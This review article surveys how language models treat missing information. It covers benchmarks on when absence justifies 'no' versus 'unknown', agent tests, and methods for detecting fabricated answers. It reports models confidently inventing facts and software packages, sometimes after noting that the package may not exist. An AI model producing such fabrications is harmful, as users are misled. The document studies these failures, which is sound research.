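Reading a record from beginning to end does not show that it is complete. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes software that certifies that an event is absent from a log only after reviewing every page. The paper warns that this review cannot rule out events that nobody logged. Few real archives could prove that they are complete, and American courts accept weaker evidence. Under the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, testimony that a diligent search found no public record can help prove that something did not happen, if a public office regularly kept records of that kind.

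### The same facts with different coverage

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA around the three conditions. Its main part has 5,000 questions in 2,500 pairs, on student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. Both items in a pair have the same question and facts, and the fact being asked about is always missing. In one item, the text indicates that the record is complete and covers the question, so the answer is "no". In the other, the record is either partial or complete only for a different scope, so the answer is "unknown". A model that always gives the same answer gets half the questions right but never both in a pair, and one that guesses at random gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

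Noticing that something is missing is a separate skill, which models can also lack. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models had trouble finding deletions even when given both the original and the edited document. Most CROWN-QA prompts avoid this difficulty by stating that the fact is absent.

Min and colleagues call a wrong "no" over-closure and a wrong "unknown" under-closure. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first prompt, they only asked whether the absence justified a negative answer. In the second, they added the rule about completeness and scope, and in the third they also told the model to reason step by step. The table gives percentages.

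| Model | Prompt | Wrong "no" | Wrong "unknown" | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| | Rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| | Rule | 13.3 | 19.6 | 67.1 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| | Rule | 44.6 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
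| | Rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too often. Gemma answered "no" to 76 per cent of the questions where it should have answered "unknown", and got fewer pairs right than random guessing would. The rule and the reasoning together helped every model a lot.

The models also detected records with the wrong scope more often than partial ones. Without the rule, Haiku got both answers right in 69 per cent of pairs where the second record had the wrong scope, but in only 26 per cent of pairs where it was partial.

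### Records that only imply they are partial

How a text conveyed its coverage made an even larger difference. Some texts state it ("this is the complete list"), and others paraphrase it ("the official registry of all" the items). In a third group, only the type of source implies it. For example, two texts list the same three papers from a fictional conference, but one attributes the list to a "master index" and the other to a "highlights digest". A digest is a selection, so a title's absence from it proves little. In a fourth group, the text mentions a complete source but does not establish that it shows everything from that source. The table gives the percentage of complete-and-partial pairs that each model got right with the rule and reasoning.

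| Model | Stated | Paraphrased | Implied | Complete source only mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.9 | 97.1 | 8.7 | 33.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 15.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 6.4 | 61.5 |

Models that were almost perfect when the text stated its coverage did worse than chance when the text only implied it. They usually treated a record as complete whether or not it was, answering "no" for 92 to 99 per cent of complete records and 78 to 93 per cent of partial ones.

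More cautious prompts did not fix this. When Min and colleagues gave Qwen the rule and then had it review its first answer, it said "no" for 54 per cent of the complete records in this group and 42 per cent of the partial ones, compared with 90 and 80 per cent without the review. The model said "no" less often but was hardly better at distinguishing complete records from partial ones.

Some of the phrases are debatable. For example, the test counts an "activity feed" as partial, but a feed could include every activity. Min and colleagues also set the correct answers through how they built the examples, rather than by asking human readers. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the errors. Even with the rule and reasoning, Haiku answered "unknown" for only 30 per cent of the highlights digests, and Gemma for 11 per cent.

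Min and colleagues also had the models write down the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence and a final judgement. In 45 to 72 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the earliest mistake was in the description of the evidence. In about a quarter, it was a misreading of the question. These written steps may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the pattern fits a model that understands the question and mistakes a selective summary for a complete list.

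### Conference proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs with real documents, using titles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language technology. Each question was whether a phrase appeared in any title in either of two collections. They gave the models every title from both collections, every title from one, or a selection from both, with text that only implied the selection was partial. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the rule and reasoning.

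| Model | Both collections in full (correct: no) | One collection in full (correct: unknown) | Selection from both (correct: unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |

The selections were again the hardest, but the balance of errors was less stable than in the artificial examples. Qwen, when given the rule but not told to reason, answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, including those where it had both collections in full.

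The other documents were American drug labels. One question was whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The models saw the whole section, a single subsection about blood pressure, or the label's Highlights, which carry a disclaimer that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug. Without the rule, Haiku wrongly answered "no" for 59 per cent of the subsections and 81 per cent of the Highlights. A doctor who relied on such an answer could miss a warning about kidney disease. With the rule and reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" for every subsection and for 85 to 100 per cent of the Highlights. The improvement is probably so large because the numbered headings and the disclaimer make it clear that the text is only part of the label.

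### Rules that the prompt states outright

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) wrote 320 scenarios for *ClosureBench* and presented each under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions. The prompt spells out the assumption, so the model does not have to infer what the record covers. In one scenario, a service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. A piece of software called Service F has passed its tests, but the record does not mention approval. The model is asked whether Service F may go into production.

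The answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. For the local closed-world assumption, the prompt lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. The answer is again "false" because the list includes "may deploy to production". If the list omitted it, the answer would be "unknown".

The rule changes the answer in 192 of the scenarios. In the other 128, the facts determine the answer under any rule, either because the conclusion follows from them or because the record explicitly states that it is false. These easy cases raise the overall scores. A program that always treated missing facts as unknown would be right 70 per cent of the time, but it would never get all three versions of any of the 192 scenarios right. The last two columns of the table cover the local closed-world versions of the 192 scenarios.

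| Model | All questions | All three versions right (192 scenarios) | Local rule, correct answer "false" | Local rule, correct answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
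| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium made the opposite error from the models in CROWN-QA. They never denied a fact that the local rule left open, but they often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the record complete. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost perfectly, so the questions were probably clear.

In another version of the test, the model acted as an agent that could approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record ruled out the request, the agent should have denied it. The DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium instead asked for more information in 21 to 23 per cent of these cases, Mistral Small in 39 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 46 per cent. Asking is safer than approving because it keeps Service F out of production, as denying would. But somebody then has to look for an approval that the record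 already shows does not exist.

Belardinelli and colleagues also changed the rule during a conversation. They declared the whole record complete, then replaced that declaration with a shorter list of facts for which the record was complete. In half of the conversations, the list still included the fact in question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 per cent of those conversations and Mistral Small in 79 per cent. Both models seem to have reacted to the loss of the general declaration, regardless of what was on the new list.

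### Four readings of "not"

ClosureBench did not test the strongest models of 2026. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested two models much stronger than those in ClosureBench on a harder task, in which the rules are circular and the answer depends on how one reads "not". For example, suppose a work rota contains only two rules: Ann works if Ben does not, and Ben works if Ann does not. Does Ann work? The rota has two consistent outcomes, one in which only Ann works and one in which only Ben does.

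| Reading | How it treats the circle | Does Ann work? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure, as in Prolog | Tries to prove each statement, and treats failure as "false" | No answer, because the program never stops |
| Well-founded | Leaves a statement undefined if its support runs only through the circle | Undefined |
| Credulous | Accepts what is true in at least one consistent outcome | Yes |
| Sceptical | Accepts only what is true in every consistent outcome | No |

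Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, used logic solvers to find the correct answer under each reading, and told the models which reading to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 95 per cent right overall but 81 per cent under the well-founded reading. In one mistake, it worked out that a statement was undefined because nothing supported it, then concluded that the statement was false.

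Three open models did far worse, scoring between 31 and 74 per cent depending on the model and the reading. They also changed their answers in more than half of the cases when Bao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules. In a follow-up on the well-founded reading, the models only translated the rules into a logic program, and a solver worked out the answer. Accuracy rose from 49–62 per cent to 74–95 per cent, because the models could mostly understand the rules but could not reliably apply the reading to them.

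When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 questions. They gave a definite answer if it held in every consistent outcome, and otherwise said they could not determine one. This default does not exactly match any of the four readings, but it is sensible when the user has not specified a rule.

Strong models can therefore apply a stated rule about negation without error, at least to artificial problems of one size. The study does not test whether they can judge whether a record is complete, because its rule sets leave nothing out.

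### Why the errors go in opposite directions

CROWN-QA found that models deny too often, while ClosureBench found that they answer "unknown" too often. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks indicate in different ways whether a record is complete, so a model that overlooks this information gives a different answer on each.

In the hardest CROWN-QA cases, the only sign that a record is partial is a phrase such as "highlights digest". If a model misses that phrase, the record looks like an ordinary list, and "no" is the natural answer when asked about something not on it. People also take omissions to mean "no" in conversation. *Coverage of Information Extraction from Sentences and Paragraphs* (Razniewski, Jain and colleagues, 2019) points out that "She was married twice" normally implies that she was not married three times. Models may well have learned this convention from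 human text.

In ClosureBench, the model has to find the relevant kind of fact in a list of technical names, then apply a rule that any missing fact of that kind is false. If it misses this declaration, it sees a logic puzzle that lacks a premise, and the natural reply is "unknown".

The format of a logic puzzle may encourage models to answer "unknown". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for about a third of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also tested in ClosureBench, chose it for 42 per cent of the questions in one dataset. A meaningless option such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. The extra option made little difference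 on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine. The option alone cannot explain the opposite errors, because CROWN-QA also offers "unknown".

The two benchmarks tested different models, so differences between the models could also contribute. But DeepSeek V4 Flash made both errors within ClosureBench. It never denied an open fact in the main test. When Belardinelli and colleagues divided the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, however, in about 30 per cent of the relevant cases it treated a fact as false because the partial source did not include it. Its tendency to deny or abstain therefore depended on how the prompt presented the sources.

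*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) varied the presentation directly and included some of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match. The agent searches the records and can then cancel one or hold back. Cancelling the only reservation in view makes sense only if there is no other. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents acted, across 16 such tasks.

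| What the agent sees | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79 | 93–100 |
| One record, and a tool description stating that the search returns only the first match | 84 | 38–81 |
| One record, with a note beside it that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One record, and a count of two matches | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

It would be unfair to criticize the models for the top row, since the search tool's description gave them no reason to expect a second record. In the next two rows, the models received almost the same warning in different places. The newest models usually heeded it when it appeared beside the result but often ignored it when it appeared in the tool's description. The earlier agents acted about as often with either warning as without one.

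Agent designers can therefore reduce these errors by reporting what a search covered along with its result. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labels that distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed and one that returned old data. It counts an empty result as "no" only if the source's coverage allows it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent in a simulated household. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a cupboard only after opening the cupboard and receiving a complete list of its contents, and it must not conclude anything about other cupboards from that list.

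## Detecting confident fabrication

If a chatbot names a wife for Turing, the user often has no record to check the name against. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of fabrication in the model itself, such as answers that change between attempts or unusual activations. These signs are fairly good at revealing that a model is guessing, but much worse at catching a model that gives the same invented name every time.

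### Asking the same question several times

If a model invents an answer, it may invent a different one on the next attempt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this to define semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The only input is a question, and the computation has three steps:

1. The software samples several answers from the model.
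2. It puts answers with the same meaning into one cluster. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a smaller language model decides.
3. It computes the entropy of the clusters.

The simplest version of the last step takes the share of answers in each cluster, *p*(*c*), as the probability of that meaning:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

Semantic entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy a lot. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

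The table shows the entropy of some possible sets of ten replies to "Who was Alan Turing's wife?"

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | Are they right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different names | 2.30 | No |
| One invented name nine times, another name once | 0.33 | No |
| One invented name ten times | 0 | No |
| "He never married", in ten different wordings | 0 | Yes |
| "He never married" five times, "I don't know" five times | 0.69 | Half are, and the rest do no great harm |

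(Some papers use logarithms to base 2, which would make the first two values 3.32 and 0.47.)

The measure correctly flags the ten different names. But ten copies of an invented name get the same score as ten correct denials, so low entropy cannot show that an answer is correct. A threshold of 0.5 would also accept the nearly unanimous fabrication in the second row and reject the much better replies in the last row.

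Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The best alternative, asking the model whether its own answer is true, reached 70 per cent.

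Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant to catch "confabulations", their word for wrong answers that change with the random numbers used in sampling. They point out that it does not help with errors that a model has learned and makes consistently. They also left out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, so the study provides no evidence about questions whose correct answer is that there is none.

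Consistent errors are fairly common. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers to each SQuAD question from Llama 3 8B. For about 12 per cent of the questions it got wrong, all ten answers were identical. The share with zero entropy is probably higher, since wrong answers can agree in meaning but differ in wording. They tried to fix this by training models to give more varied answers. The training increased variation in meaning mostly where the model was wrong, and the detection score on SQuAD rose modestly, from 0.71 to 0.76. Many consistent errors must have remained.

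Semantic entropy did worse in a larger comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. The comparison used only five samples per question, which may explain part of the difference. *HalluScan*, another 2026 benchmark, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", but the invented names in the table contradict this.

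High entropy can also be misleading. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". Both were right, but the method put them in separate clusters and flagged the answer because the year doesn't imply the full date. It could do the same with two correct denials about Turing, "He never married" and "He was engaged to Joan Clarke but never married", because the first doesn't imply the second.

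For longer texts, such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This works for most claims but could go wrong when a claim describes something that does not exist. Given the false claim that Turing's wife was called Joan, a model would probably write "Who was Turing's wife?", which presupposes that he had one.

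*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that needs no new questions. It resamples the original prompt 25 times and checks whether each new text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy of the results across these three categories, so it is 0 whether all 25 texts support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

### Cross-questioning a model about its own answer

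Detectives interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions, because people who invent a story rarely invent the same details. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to academic references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each of six models generate 1,000 titles of supposedly real computer science works. The share of titles that did not exist ranged from 47 per cent for GPT-4 to 77 per cent for a small Llama 2 model.

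They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways:

- A direct question asks whether the work exists. The researchers asked it ten times, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.
- An indirect question asks who wrote the work. They asked it three times in separate sessions, and the score is the average overlap between the lists of authors.

For GPT-4, the best direct question scored 0.89 at separating real titles from invented ones, and the indirect question scored 0.88. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question gave the best results for every model, although neither kind worked well on the smallest models.

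Direct and indirect questions have different weaknesses. Models often answered "yes" to direct questions about invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic. Indirect questions failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it attributed the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

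The same thing could happen with Turing. Suppose a model names Joan Clarke as his wife, and the software prompts it three times for where the couple met. The model might well answer "Bletchley Park" each time, because Clarke and Turing did work there. The answers would match each other and the historical record, even though Clarke was never his wife. Consistent details are better evidence that the model has not invented a wife entirely, since it would be unlikely to make up the same wedding twice.

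Disagreement is also hard to interpret. A model may have learned that a paper exists without learning who wrote it, in which case its guesses about the authors will differ. Agrawal and colleagues also gave a score of zero to replies such as "I could not find this reference". A low score can therefore mean that the work does not exist or that the model does not know its authors.

Software that checks a suspicious value should first ask the model directly whether any value exists, because asking for details presupposes that one does. A "no" is still only the model's own statement and needs a source like any other answer.

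### Probes and false associations

A probe uses the model's activations to estimate whether an answer is fabricated, so it can work from a single answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent design. A small network takes the activations from every layer at the end of an answer and computes the probability that the answer is a hallucination. The researchers trained it on answers they had marked as right or wrong. Its average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across five models, at most about 0.03 better than a much simpler probe on the last layer.

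Suresh and colleagues also used the probe to choose a response. If the probe flags the first answer, the software generates another, and if the probe flags that too, the software abstains. If a user asks who Turing's wife was, this procedure could block an invented name, but the user would get "He never married" only if the model happened to produce it as the second answer.

In the OpenHalDet comparison, probes did better than methods based on sampling. The table gives average scores on question answering, where 0.5 is chance.

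| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Agreement with other sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on marked answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

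Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, when a simple probe scored 0.69 and semantic entropy 0.79. The studies used different models, probes and numbers of samples, so it is hard to say which difference led to the conflicting results. The probe in the table also had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same datasets as the test. In the earlier study, the probe got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset, which is usual in practice.

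Sampling is also slower, because the model has to generate extra answers. But neither approach was best everywhere, and some probes in *OpenHalDet* scored below 0.6 on question answering. The comparison left out all abstentions, so it does not show how any detector scores a reply like "I don't know".

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that the probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is true. For example, a model with no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston may wrongly guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, but this error draws on a real association, since Obama lived there for many years.

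The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 questions based on Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classified the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

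| Detector for Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

These detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well. The best probe was mediocre at separating associated errors from correct answers, and the probability of the answer was no better than chance. The cut-off between associated and unassociated errors is somewhat arbitrary, but a difference this large is unlikely to depend on its exact position.

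The researchers also tried to train the model to refuse, using 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors as examples to refuse and 1,000 it had answered correctly as examples to answer. The trained model refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to tell associated errors from facts. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions that had led to such errors.

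Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most views on Wikipedia, they made up about 29 per cent of all errors, compared with about 1 per cent among those with the fewest. GPT-3's answer that Turing's wife was Sara Turing, who was his mother, looks like an associated error. A probe would probably be better at catching an invented wife for the obscure clerk than for Turing, but the study did not test this, because every question in it had an answer. A three-way probe for true, false and neither might do better, but it is also untested on questions that have no answer.

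### Errors made with high certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model shows uncertainty when it gives a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. They gave three open models general-knowledge questions and identified those that each model answered correctly every time when asked directly. They then put the same questions in other prompts that should not have changed the answer, and collected the cases where the model answered incorrectly.

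Steering can only help a model find an answer it has already learned, so it can be used to check whether the model still had the right information in these cases. It corrected up to 22 per cent of these errors, but less than 8 per cent of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though most of both remained.

The most troubling errors are those a model makes with high certainty even though it has the correct answer. Simhi and colleagues found them in 9 to 43 per cent of cases, and they were more consistent across prompts than other errors. General methods for reducing hallucinations, which often use low certainty as a warning, did disproportionately badly on them. A probe trained on these errors did 1 to 5 per cent better than the general methods.

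If a model had learned that Turing never married but still confidently named a wife, the error would not show up as low probability or as disagreement between samples. Rewording the question could reveal it by getting the model to give the right answer.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) builds a classification on this idea. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if an equivalent wording of the question produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if the error recurs whatever the wording. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that changes from one sample to the next. A test that only used equivalent wordings would keep a false presupposition in all of them. For example, "Who was Turing's wife?" presupposes that he had one, so "Did Turing ever marry?" is not equivalent and would be left out.

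### Looking the answer up

The tests described so far all depend on the model, so an error that the model has learned thoroughly can pass every one. Checking an external source avoids this problem, but an empty search proves that something does not exist only if the source is complete for what the question covers.

Fabrication is easiest to detect when a model names a software package. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. Publishing a package on npm means adding it to the registry, so if a search of the registry finds nothing, npm has no such package at that moment.

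Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, used registries in this way to test 17 open models. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many because they named something that does not exist. One request was to load settings with the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, replied with installation instructions, example code and a security tip. Fifteen of the other models also treated the package as real.

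Overall, the models fabricated code for 54 per cent of the impossible requests and refused 31 per cent. The fabrication rate was 94 per cent for non-existent npm packages but only 14 per cent for misspelled names of real packages, so the models were much better at detecting a name that looked wrong than one that looked right but had never existed. General caution does not explain the refusals, since the models wrongly refused just one of 1,547 matched requests that were possible.

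Larger models did much better on requests that were impossible in theory, such as a program that breaks a mathematical limit. Size helped less with non-existent packages, and the largest models still fabricated answers 85 per cent of the time when asked about npm and Rust packages. A model can learn a mathematical limit from many textbooks, but no text is likely to mention that "dotenv-vault-lite" does not exist, so a lookup can provide information that the training text lacks.

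A registry check is cheap and reliable, but it has several gaps:

- **Its result can go out of date.** Attackers can register a name that models tend to invent and fill the package with harmful code. The package then exists, and the check passes it.
- **A real package can have the invented name.** One model recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package with that name exists, but it is for an unrelated statistical method.
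- **The false part may not be a name.** Of all the fabrications, 47 per cent used something that did not exist, which a registry or a test import would catch. Another 43 per cent used only real code and made false claims about what it did.

Scope matters as well. A company may keep private packages of its own, and their absence from npm proves nothing about whether they exist.

Dasu and colleagues also identify a warning sign that software can detect without looking anything up. In 19 per cent of the fabrications, the model first wrote that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then produced the code anyway. Software could stop the output at that point and ask the user what to do.

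For some things, the open web is almost as complete as a registry. Agrawal and colleagues classified a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. Publishers want people to find their papers, so a title with no results is very probably not real. An empty search is weaker evidence that an obscure clerk never married, because nobody would have had a reason to put the marriage online.

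A checker for open sources therefore needs a way to report that it found nothing decisive. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, including about a million with GPT-5-mini. They split a sample of the articles into single claims and compared these with Wikipedia. Another model marked each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient (the evidence does not settle it). The software searched only for the subject's name, so that an article could not influence the evidence used to check it.

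Wikipedia covered 567 of the 1,000 subjects in a random sample. It supported 68.4 per cent of the claims about them, refuted only 1.2 per cent and had insufficient evidence to judge the other 30.5 per cent. For the other 433 subjects, the researchers used 133 other selected websites and found usable evidence for 311. That evidence supported 57.6 per cent of the claims about those 311 subjects, refuted 0.6 per cent and was insufficient to judge 41.8 per cent.

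The first article was about a well-known engineer, and the rest followed links from it to increasingly obscure subjects. The evidence was insufficient to judge 4 per cent of claims about subjects one link away and 43 per cent of claims about subjects six links away. The share of refuted claims never exceeded 2 per cent. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the increase reflects a lack of evidence about obscure subjects rather than more false claims by the model.

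This conclusion overrates the model's accuracy. Sources rarely record what did not happen, so they can seldom refute an invented detail about an obscure person. If a model invents a wife for the clerk, no website will say that he never married her, so the claim will be marked insufficient. For subjects in Wikipedia, the share of claims that are false could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Treating every insufficient claim as false would overstate the share, since many details that Wikipedia leaves out are true.

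A biography saying that Turing never married refutes any name a model gives for his wife. Software should still check "Turing never married" as a separate claim, because refuting "Joan Clarke" does not rule out a different wife.

### Which methods separate the three cases

The last table compares the methods on three examples. In the first, a model consistently says that Turing never married. In the second, it guesses varying names for the clerk's wife, who existed but whose name it never learned. In the third, it gives Turing the same invented wife every time. The entries for probes and cross-questioning are partly predictions, because the studies did not include questions about absent values.

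| Method | Absent value, correctly denied | Unknown value, guessed | Confident fabrication | Separates all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Low | High | Low | No |
| Asking again for details | There are none to ask for | Details vary | Details may agree if they come from a real person | No |
| Asking whether any value exists | "No" | "Yes", "no" or "I don't know" | "No", if the model has learned this | Sometimes |
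| Probe trained on wrong answers | Untested | Usually flagged | Often missed for famous subjects | No |
| Search of a complete record | No entry, which confirms the denial | Finds her name | No entry, which refutes the name | Yes |
| Search of open sources | Supported, if a source says he never married | Usually insufficient | Refuted, if a source says he never married | Only if a source states the absence |
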